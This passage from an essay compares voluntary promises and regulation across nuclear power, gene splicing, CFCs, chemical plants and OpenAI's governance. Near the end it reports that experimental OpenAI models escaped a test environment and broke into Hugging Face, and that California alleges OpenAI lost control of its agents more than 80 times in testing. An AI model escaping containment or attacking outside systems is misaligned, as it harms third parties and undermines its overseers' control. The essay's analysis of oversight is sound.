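Even with these accidents, nuclear power kills far fewer people than coal. The website Our World in Data estimates about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity from coal, 3 from gas and 0.03 from nuclear. (A terawatt-hour would supply about 100,000 American homes for a year.) Most of the deaths from coal come from air pollution during normal operation. The nuclear figure includes deaths from the Fukushima evacuation but only about 430 from Chernobyl. Using a World Health Organization estimate of 9,000 Chernobyl deaths instead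 would raise the nuclear rate to about 0.1, still more than 200 times lower than coal's.

If regulation kept utilities burning coal, it may have led to more deaths. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, blames safety oversight for a tenfold increase in the cost of building American nuclear plants. Plants had been getting cheaper as companies built more of them, but costs began to rise around 1970. With fewer plants under construction, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely.

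The tenfold figure overstates the effect of regulation. Longstreth and colleagues also list rising wages, expensive borrowing and slower growth in electricity demand as causes. Costs began rising nine years before the Three Mile Island accident, so the response to it cannot have started the rise, though it made delays worse. The first reactor at Pennsylvania's Beaver Valley plant got its operating licence six years after its construction permit, while the second, which was still unfinished when the accident happened in 1979, took thirteen years.

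Costs rose much more gradually in France, where the state utility built a few standard designs in large numbers. This suggests that changing rules and one-off designs raised costs more than strictness itself did. Meeting a new requirement costs far more once a plant is under construction than while it is still being designed. Much of what the industry calls over-regulation arose because utilities ordered so many large reactors before anyone had settled how to make them safe.

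The over-regulation argument is stronger against closing plants that already work. After Fukushima, Germany shut down almost half of its nuclear capacity at once and replaced much of the lost electricity with coal power and imports. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimate that this cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. But containment buildings, which American regulators insisted on, are a large part of why Three Mile Island did less harm than Chernobyl, so nuclear power's low death rate does not show that the safety rules were unnecessary.

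In the 1990s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was criticised as both too harsh and too lenient. In a 1994 survey by consultants for several utilities, 41 per cent of the plant employees who responded reported retribution by the NRC for refusing its requests. In 1997 Congress's auditor, by contrast, criticised the NRC for tolerating declining performance at some plants. In 1998 a senator threatened to cut the NRC's budget by a third unless it changed. In 2000 the NRC introduced a system that matches its response to how much each problem matters for safety. Both the industry and a prominent critic praised the new system.

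### Loosening the rules, 2025 and 2026

President Trump took up the industry's complaint in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300. He accused the NRC of "trying to insulate Americans from the most remote risks" and gave it 18 months to revise its regulations. The order also made it national policy to quadruple the country's nuclear fleet by 2050 (Martucci, 2026, *A 'wholesale revision' of US nuclear rules is on the table*). The next month, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner.

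The NRC has since proposed a 553-page overhaul of licensing. In *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, Patel (2026) describes it as possibly the most consequential in a generation. The NRC has also proposed ending the rule that plants keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even where they are already below the legal limit. Critics say the rule forces companies to spend heavily on reducing doses too small to cause measurable harm. In September, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter to the NRC's chairman that supported more efficient regulation but questioned whether anyone had assessed the combined effect of 27 new rules.

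Some of the changes look sensible. In October the NRC finalized a rule that sets firm schedules for contested hearings, which had often lasted years. The agency aims to complete most hearings within about a year without changing the safety standards, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). In November it narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to new designs and important safety issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee would still review a reactor as novel as Fermi 1.

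A September proposal to reduce reporting of non-emergency events deserves more suspicion. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 harmed nobody, but a clear warning about it could have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island. Whether the change is dangerous depends on which reports the NRC would stop collecting.

The agency had also begun to work faster before most of these rules took effect, finishing its technical review of an advanced reactor in Wyoming in 18 months, nine months ahead of schedule. Longstreth and colleagues, who want more reactors, prefer narrow reforms like these to sweeping ones and warn that the public must be able to see that the NRC is independent. They particularly worry about start-ups, which may take larger risks with a demonstration reactor when the alternative is bankruptcy. Liability will do little to restrain such companies. Reactors under 100 megawatts do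 not contribute to the industry's shared layer of cover, and liability for an accident at one is still capped at $560 million, the figure Congress set in 1957.

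## Promises by scientists and companies: gene splicing, CFCs and chemical plants, 1974 to today

Utilities that joined INPO knew that a federal regulator could close a plant that ignored INPO's advice. Most public promises about technology carry no comparable threat of enforcement. In 1974 leading biologists promised to put off some gene-splicing experiments, and they did. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, promised in 1975 to stop producing them if good evidence showed that they did harm, then spent a decade opposing limits on them. After the Bhopal disaster of 1984, American chemical companies promised to run cleaner and safer plants, but the main studies have found no sign that the promise reduced pollution.

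### The pause on gene splicing

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA with enzymes and join pieces from different species, making what is called recombinant DNA. If they attached a piece to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply, a flask of bacteria would make billions of copies of that piece. They usually used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut and can swap genes with bacteria that cause disease.

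Paul Berg of Stanford University was working with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some animals. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, worried that the tumour genes might get into *E. coli* and then into laboratory workers. Berg could not be certain that his staff were safe, so he held off. By the summer of 1973, however, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, where it worked. Scientists at a conference that year asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy asked Berg to do so.

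In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter asking scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment until the hazards had been better assessed or ways had been found to contain them. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. Berg and his colleagues admitted that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated" and called for an international meeting early the next year.

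Every laboratory observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Berg's group had the Academy's backing, unlike Szilard, who could not even get physicists to delay publishing in 1939. Those who signed the letter, including Cohen and Boyer, were also giving up experiments they could have done before almost anyone else. The pause they requested did not affect most biological research.

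### Matching containment to risk

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975, along with several lawyers and 16 journalists. Most of the scientists agreed that gene-splicing research should resume under strict rules. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) set out the main principle that containment should match the estimated risk. They thought some experiments too dangerous for any existing laboratory, but also expected that many of their fears might prove exaggerated.

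The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research in the United States, turned the recommendations into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment (P) and a level of biological containment (EK).

| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard laboratory practice |
| P2 | A few extra precautions, such as not creating airborne droplets |
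| P3 | Lower air pressure inside the laboratory, so that air flows in and not out |
| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving |
| EK1 | K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that is unlikely to colonise the gut |
| EK2 | A weakened strain, with about one bacterium in 100 million surviving outside the laboratory |
| EK3 | A weakened strain that researchers have also tested by feeding it to animals |

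A risky experiment needed both kinds of protection because neither was perfect. A millilitre of dense culture holds roughly a billion bacteria, so even with an EK2 strain, about ten would survive a spill of that size.

The NIH could cut off the funding of anyone who broke the guidelines. It had no such power over private companies, but *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) reports that companies complied voluntarily. Congress considered several bills and passed none.

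Local governments went further. On the evening the NIH announced its guidelines, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, held a hearing on whether to allow the research. A citizens' board met twice a week that autumn to question scientists. In February 1977 the city passed an ordinance that added a biohazards committee and regular inspections, as *Issues in Science and Technology* recounts. Cambridge then became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that the local rules made the industry's growth possible. The rules did not prevent that growth, but the two universities would have attracted companies anyway.

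Experience soon showed that most gene-splicing experiments were much less dangerous than people had feared, but relaxing the rules still took a long political fight. The NIH did not revise them until December 1978 (Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*). The revised rules required a broader advisory committee, and six of its 14 new members were not biologists. In January 1980 the NIH lowered the physical containment required for many experiments with K-12, the strain used in about 80 per cent of all studies, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

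Some of the early precautions were therefore unnecessary, but nobody could have known that in 1974, and the burden was small. A few laboratories lost several months, and others spent money on containment that they later stopped using. The scientists came close to following Collingridge's advice, because they chose precautions that they could reverse if they found them to be mistaken. Gene splicing is also the only one of these cases in which people wrote the rules before the technology was widely used.

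### What Asilomar left out

The scientists who wanted to do the experiments set the agenda at Asilomar, and they limited it to laboratory safety. The biologist Robert Sinsheimer complained in 1975 that the meeting had not explicitly considered the wider social and ethical implications of the research. Inf'OGM (2025), a French campaign group, has revived his criticism. The historian Charles Weiner later wrote that Asilomar dealt with "the means, not the ends" (quoted by GMWatch, 2025, another campaign group).

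The Asilomar agenda also left out biological weapons, which the Biological Weapons Convention seemed to have dealt with, though the Soviet Union was secretly breaking it. The narrow agenda made it possible to reach agreement in four days, and a meeting of biologists could not have stopped the Soviet programme. But Asilomar's success provides very little evidence about how to govern deliberate misuse.

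About 300 people gathered at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary, and the organisers deliberately invited younger scientists and people from other fields. Weapons and AI were on the agenda this time. Over the next three months, the participants drafted what they called entreaties and published the 27 that at least a tenth of them had endorsed (Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*). They did not agree on a joint statement. One entreaty condemned biological weapons, and another called for safeguards in AI tools for biology and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

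Because the threshold was so low, the entreaties are a collection of proposals rather than a consensus. A consensus would have been much harder to reach than in 1975. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the tools for altering genes have become cheap, easy to use and widely available, so a few hundred scientists can no longer speak for everyone who has them. Participants at the meeting discussed Evo 2, an AI model that predicts and generates genetic sequences. Its developers had left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Within a month of its publication, a user had put the data back and posted the altered model online.

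Some groups rejected the whole approach in an open statement, reported in GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025), that challenged the meeting's democratic legitimacy and argued that scientists must not regulate themselves. What happened in the 1970s partly supports them, since a government agency and a city council gave Asilomar's recommendations much of their force.

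### How CFCs destroy ozone

General Motors' laboratories developed chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in the 1920s as a safe fluid for refrigerators. DuPont sold them under the name Freon. They were cheap and non-toxic, and by the 1970s manufacturers also used them in spray cans and insulating foam and to clean electronic parts. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air.

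In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out what would happen to them. CFCs slowly drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom (Cl) takes one oxygen atom from a molecule of ozone (O₃) and then passes it to a loose oxygen atom:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine comes out unchanged and can react with more ozone. One atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction removes it. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, so its loss endangers people on the ground.

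### DuPont's promise

DuPont owned more than half of America's capacity to make CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's. One of its vice-presidents told Congress in 1974 that the theory that CFCs deplete ozone was "purely speculative", according to Multinational Monitor (1990), a magazine critical of big companies. In a newspaper advertisement on 30 June 1975, DuPont promised that it was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if "reputable evidence" showed that some of these chemicals caused a health hazard by depleting ozone. *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace case study, adds that within weeks a trade magazine quoted DuPont's chairman calling the theory "a science fiction tale".

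The advertisement did not define reputable evidence or name anyone to judge it, which left the decision with DuPont.

According to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997), which draws on interviews with DuPont officials, the company then helped pay for academic research and asked the government to wait two or three years for the results. It also warned that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. Johnson Wax, one of DuPont's customers, did not wait for the results and announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. Other large companies followed. The United States banned most CFC aerosols from October 1978.

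In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to limit other uses of CFCs, and DuPont helped found a trade group to oppose the limits. The case for regulation then weakened. The National Academy of Sciences had predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the ozone, but in 1982 and 1983 it cut the estimate to between 2 and 4 per cent. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes because nobody would pay more for them while CFCs were legal.

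In a later position statement, DuPont said it had expected ozone to decline slowly and scientists to settle the question quickly, so there was time to wait. This was a fair argument for waiting two or three years, but a much weaker one for waiting thirteen. One of the main CFCs stays in the air for about a century on average, so roughly half of any quantity released is still there 70 years later. By the time anyone could measure the damage, the CFCs already in the air were going to cause much more.

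### The Montreal Protocol and the reversal of 1988

In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. No model had predicted this, and scientists disagreed about whether CFCs were the cause. The next summer two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, calculated that if CFC production kept growing, significant ozone loss would follow in almost every scenario. In September 1986 DuPont publicly supported an international limit on CFCs, but not an immediate cut.

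Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and agreed to halve CFC production by the end of the century. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out. It also provided for regular scientific reviews, after which its members could tighten the limits.

Early in 1988 three US senators asked DuPont to honour its 1975 promise. On 4 March its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused, saying the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. On 15 March an international panel of scientists reported that ozone had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent over much of the northern hemisphere, and by up to 6 per cent in winter. McFarland was the panel's only industry member. On 24 March Heckert wrote to one of the senators, Robert Stafford, that DuPont would phase out CFCs completely.

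He gave no date (Los Angeles Times, *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*). A few weeks later, 15 makers of foam food containers agreed to stop using CFCs by the end of the year (Los Angeles Times, *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*).

DuPont has always said that it followed the science. One of its officials told Congress that nobody discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision. The timing supports DuPont's account, because the panel had just supplied the measurements that Heckert thought were missing. But Maxwell and Briscoe show that the more important decision came in 1986, when the cause of the Antarctic hole was still in dispute.

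By then, Steed and the head of the trade group had also concluded that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted. An international agreement suited DuPont better because it would also bind European companies, which had gone on selling CFCs for aerosols after the American ban. CFCs were no longer very profitable, because the aerosol ban had left American producers with too many factories and CFC prices had not risen in real terms for more than a decade. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large companies knew how to make them.

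The evidence best explains why DuPont acted in March 1988 and not a year later. Regulation probably mattered most overall, because without it the substitutes would have had no market. If DuPont had kept its promise on its own in 1980, its customers could have bought CFCs from other companies, and the ozone layer would have benefited little. That is a reason to doubt the value of such a promise from a single company, but it does not excuse DuPont for lobbying against rules that would have let it keep the promise without losing customers to competitors.

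The company did not get everything it hoped for. Electronics firms switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning their circuit boards. Congress taxed the extra profits on the remaining CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes because they also damaged ozone. In 1990 the treaty's members agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries switch. The ozone layer is now slowly recovering.

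### Bhopal and Responsible Care

On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. The reaction sent a cloud of poisonous gas over the city that killed thousands of people. The next year, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia. By 1990 only 14 per cent of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30 per cent in 1980, and people made little distinction between companies.

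The industry's American trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which its members ratified in 1989. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to work on reducing pollution but set no targets. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) observe that a company could meet the requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each year companies assessed their own progress and sent the results to the association. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it never had.

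King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. American plants must report their toxic chemical releases to the EPA. The researchers weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's total with the total expected for a plant of its size in the same industry.

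Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to join Responsible Care, and in the simplest comparison, members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The industry cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully report great progress, but improvement sped up after 1990 only among companies that had not joined.

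The second result is weaker than it looks because, as Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, it rests on the few companies that joined or left during the study. They also object that the first comparison could mislead in either direction, since companies might join because they found it hard to cut pollution or because they were going to cut it anyway.

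To deal with this, they looked for factors that might lead a company to join without directly affecting pollution at the plant being studied. If local pressure forces a company to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, joining then costs the company less, but its plant in Louisiana is no cleaner. The published study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), applied this method to 3,278 plants and 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equivalent to nearly four years of reductions.

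The method works only if a company doesn't apply in Louisiana what it learns in New Jersey, and that possibility is hard to rule out. An earlier draft of the study, with fewer plants, mostly found no difference. It is safer to conclude that Responsible Care failed to cut pollution than that it increased pollution.

The results for accidents were different. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), by the same researchers, found that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. A second method also found a reduction, but less than a quarter as large. A likely reason for the difference is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and makes the news, while legal pollution mostly harms other people. Managers therefore already wanted to prevent accidents, and the codes told them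 how.

### Adding outside auditors

In 2002 the industry answered its critics by saying it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system, as reported in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 every member also needed a certificate from independent auditors, who visited its headquarters and plants. King and Lenox had suggested something similar. They thought self-regulation needed "informed outsiders" who could check on members and punish them, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did for INPO.

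The auditors had no measurable effect on emissions or accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change, using 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years, but serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest improvement.

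*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), an early version of the emissions study, suggests why. The auditors certified that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, but they did not require any particular level of emissions. By 2002 the law also covered about three-quarters of what Responsible Care originally asked for, up from 13 per cent in 1988, so a voluntary programme had less to add.

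### Why some promises held

The promises that people kept on time differed from the others in four ways. They had a defined trigger or target, an outsider could judge whether the promiser had met them, breaking them carried a penalty, and the promiser could bear the cost of keeping them.

| Promise | Trigger or target | Outside judge | Penalty | Cost of keeping it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
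| Gene-splicing pause, 1974 | Two named types of experiment | An international meeting, mostly of scientists | None at first, loss of NIH money from 1976 | Months of delay | Kept |
| DuPont, 1975 | "Reputable evidence" | None | None | Sales lost to rivals | Phase-out announced after 13 years |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Dated limits on production | Scientific panels and other members | Trade restrictions | Moderate once substitutes existed | Kept and strengthened |
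| Responsible Care, 1989 | Continuous improvement | None until 2005 | Expulsion, never used | Spending at every plant, year after year | No measured cut in pollution |

Four famous cases cannot show how much each feature matters, but they do show that no feature is always necessary or always sufficient. The biologists kept their promise for months without any formal penalty for breaking it, because keeping it demanded little of them and a breach would have shamed a scientist in front of the whole field. Responsible Care added outside auditors in 2005, but they had no pollution limit to enforce.

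A clear target also makes the other features easier to provide. In 2018 scientists who monitor the atmosphere noticed that emissions of a banned CFC were rising. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese government acted. Outsiders could catch this violation because the limit was zero and anyone with the right instruments could measure the gas. They could not have caught a company breaking a promise to improve continuously, and AI companies' pledges have the same problem when they set no measurable threshold.

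Government policy partly determines how much it costs a company to keep a promise. DuPont could afford to give up CFCs only after a treaty bound its rivals as well. A company that sincerely wants to keep an expensive promise therefore has good reason to lobby for a law that holds its competitors to the same terms, so a company's lobbying is better evidence of its intentions than its advertising.

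Andrew King adds that successful programmes have a way to revise their rules (Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*). The NIH loosened its rules as evidence came in, and the members of the Montreal Protocol tightened theirs. Who can make the changes also matters. The NIH's committee, which included non-biologists, debated each proposal in public, while a chemical company in Responsible Care could set its own targets and change them without asking anyone.

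## AI developers' promises of broad benefit, 2015 to 2026

DuPont made its promise about CFCs in a newspaper advertisement, on terms that let the company decide when to keep it. AI developers have put their promises into charters, tax filings, share structures and agreements with governments, so these are easier to track. Since 2025, developers have dropped several of the promises that would have cost them most. The strongest remaining promises are those that state officials can enforce.

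### OpenAI's founding aim and Charter

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. They feared that Google, which owned the leading AI company DeepMind, would build the most powerful AI first and answer to its shareholders. They said OpenAI would work for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Donors gave it $130.5 million, according to an open letter by Not For Private Gain (2025), a coalition of legal experts, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees.

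In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI gave its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to put someone else's interests first.

In the Charter's most unusual clause, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. That threshold is more exact than DuPont's "reputable evidence", but OpenAI would still decide whether a rival shared its values and how close it was. The two-year condition no longer looks remote. Not For Private Gain quotes Altman's prediction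 that someone would probably develop AGI during President Trump's current term, which ends in January 2029.

### A limit on profit

By 2019 OpenAI needed billions of dollars for computing, far more than donors would give. It set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control and capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. Investors and employees also signed agreements that the Charter came first, even at the expense of their own stakes.

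Altman told Congress in May 2023 that these arrangements would keep OpenAI focused on its mission, and that the nonprofit alone would govern AGI once it existed.

That November, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal power to remove him but could not keep the company together without him.

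### The restructuring of 2025

In late 2024 investors put another $6.6 billion into OpenAI, which would turn into debt unless it became a more conventional company. That December OpenAI proposed to hand its business to a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. The nonprofit would become a charity for health care, education and science, and would have no control over the AI.

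Not For Private Gain asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop this plan. The attorneys general could intervene because they supervise charities on behalf of the people those charities exist to serve, in this case all of humanity. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, and it completed a revised restructuring on 28 October. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune (2025) that his office would not oppose the restructuring in court.

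The conditions on OpenAI's recapitalization are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI's nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before changing the company's mission or control. A San Francisco court settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

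OpenAI gave up the profit caps and the nonprofit's special right to govern AGI. In exchange, the nonprofit received 26 per cent of the company's shares, then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant entitling it to more if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

To see how this changed the public's share, suppose the old caps added up to $1 trillion, an invented figure because OpenAI has not published the real one. If the company eventually paid out $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received almost nothing under the caps, but its 26 per cent share would bring it $130 billion. If the company paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4 trillion under the caps but would now get $1.3 trillion. The new terms are worse for the nonprofit once payouts pass about $1.35 trillion (1 ÷ 0.74), so it loses in the case the caps were meant for, an enormous success, though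 the warrant would narrow the gap.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls the final plan "a substantial improvement" on the first proposal but still contrary to the charity's purpose. The nonprofit and the business had almost the same board members, so directors would often be supervising themselves. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did try in 2023, when it removed chief executive Sam Altman, but he was reinstated within days, which supports Weissman's pessimism.

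### The tax filings and the 2026 principles

American charities describe their mission on an annual tax form, and the tax authority can use the description to judge whether they deserve their tax exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares OpenAI's forms for 2016 to 2024. The 2018 form dropped the aim of openly sharing plans and capabilities. The 2024 form, which became public in November 2025, cut the statement to one sentence, which said that OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It no longer mentioned safety or freedom from financial pressure.

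Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, quotes Tufts University professor Alnoor Ebrahim, who sees the removal of "safely" as a sign that profit now matters more to OpenAI than safety. Gioino also reports that the word had appeared in every earlier form, but Willison found it only in the forms for 2022 and 2023, though earlier ones mentioned "safe" AI. The new sentence closely matches the mission in the 2018 Charter, so the missing word is weak evidence that OpenAI's priorities changed. The missing line about financial return is stronger evidence, because by then OpenAI had taken billions of dollars from investors who expected a return.

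In April, Altman (2026) published five new principles in *Our principles*: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He mentioned neither the Charter nor its clause on when OpenAI would stop competing. Instead, he wrote that OpenAI expected periods when it would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further", but did not say what would start one. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concludes that OpenAI will no longer step aside for a safer rival. In June, OpenAI (2026) named the five principles, not the Charter, as the guide to its work.

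The principles have not legally replaced the Charter. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, and the agreement with California requires the company to publish it as the principles it will follow in carrying out its mission. But the clause is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would bind the company more firmly. In September the coalition asked OpenAI to confirm that the clause still applied and explain how it would work. Altman had promised in April to be transparent about changes to OpenAI's principles, and he could easily have started by addressing the Charter.

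### "Built for broad benefit"

*Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), published on 8 June, set out OpenAI's plan for spreading the gains from AI. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the company three goals: to build an automated AI researcher, to speed up the economy while sharing the gains widely, and to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI".

Altman and Pachocki begin with electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s, and acknowledge that many of its benefits spread unevenly. But most American farms got power only after federal lending for rural lines began in 1935, and Altman and Pachocki mention neither the loans nor the cooperatives that built the lines. They want AI to be affordable for everyone but don't give a price or a date, or say where the money would come from for people who cannot pay. They also understate the growth that followed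 electrification, putting the rise in average income by the end of the century at about 50 per cent, when American output per person grew roughly fivefold between 1920 and 2000.

Altman and Pachocki make the comparison with cars in a footnote on "AI resilience", their term for the people, institutions and systems that would help a society foresee disruption by AI, cope with it and recover quickly. They argue that cars became broadly beneficial only because societies built seat belts, traffic laws, driving licences, crash tests and roads around them. That is largely right, but the first federal safety standards for new cars took effect only in 1968, after about 1.6 million people had died on American roads.

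The definition also leaves most of the work to society. But a seat belt is part of the car, and many manufacturers fitted good ones only when the law required it. Elsewhere in the plan, Altman and Pachocki accept that powerful AI must be safe and under human control, but they do not explain which protections OpenAI would pay for and which it would leave to everyone else.

Altman and Pachocki's most ambitious proposal is an international organisation that could coordinate the leading AI projects and, when needed, slow them down so that safety could keep pace. Governments failed to agree on a stronger body for atomic energy in 1946, but competing countries later accepted the same limits on CFCs under the Montreal Protocol. Altman and Pachocki do not propose who could order a slowdown or on what evidence. OpenAI's first goal, automating AI research, would speed development up. They argue that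 researchers need AI's help to make AI safe. They may be right, but faster development makes an agreed way to slow down more urgent.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman published with the company on 30 November, went a little further. Downes (2026) quotes its two principles in a commentary. The first is that there should be "evolving limits" on how smart AI becomes relative to people, and the second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability. Downes considers this a fancy way of proposing no limits. He is right about the first principle, since a limit that can be moved whenever it becomes inconvenient restrains nobody. The second could work much like licensing if someone other than the developer judged the safeguards.

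### The safety committee's first year

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that about 700 AI agents took part. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". They realised their models were behind the attack only a week after it happened, once Hugging Face had made it public.

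The 2025 conditions put this kind of danger under the nonprofit's supervision. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the safety committee knew about the earlier warning signs. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance. But the committee's members are part-time, and the coalition found no public evidence that it had its own staff.

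Until September, Kolter was also the only nonprofit director who did not sit on the company's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, became the second that month, which met California's deadline about six weeks early. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, notes that the other nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still serve on both boards. OpenAI is also preparing to sell shares to the public and filed preliminary papers in June, according to AP (2026).

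California has since sued both the nonprofit and the company. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta based the case on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, not on the 2025 agreement. If he wins, developers will have more reason to make sure their public assurances about safety are true.

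In November OpenAI began letting four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes this as a pilot. No law requires OpenAI to continue the assessments.

### Anthropic's trust and Google's pledge

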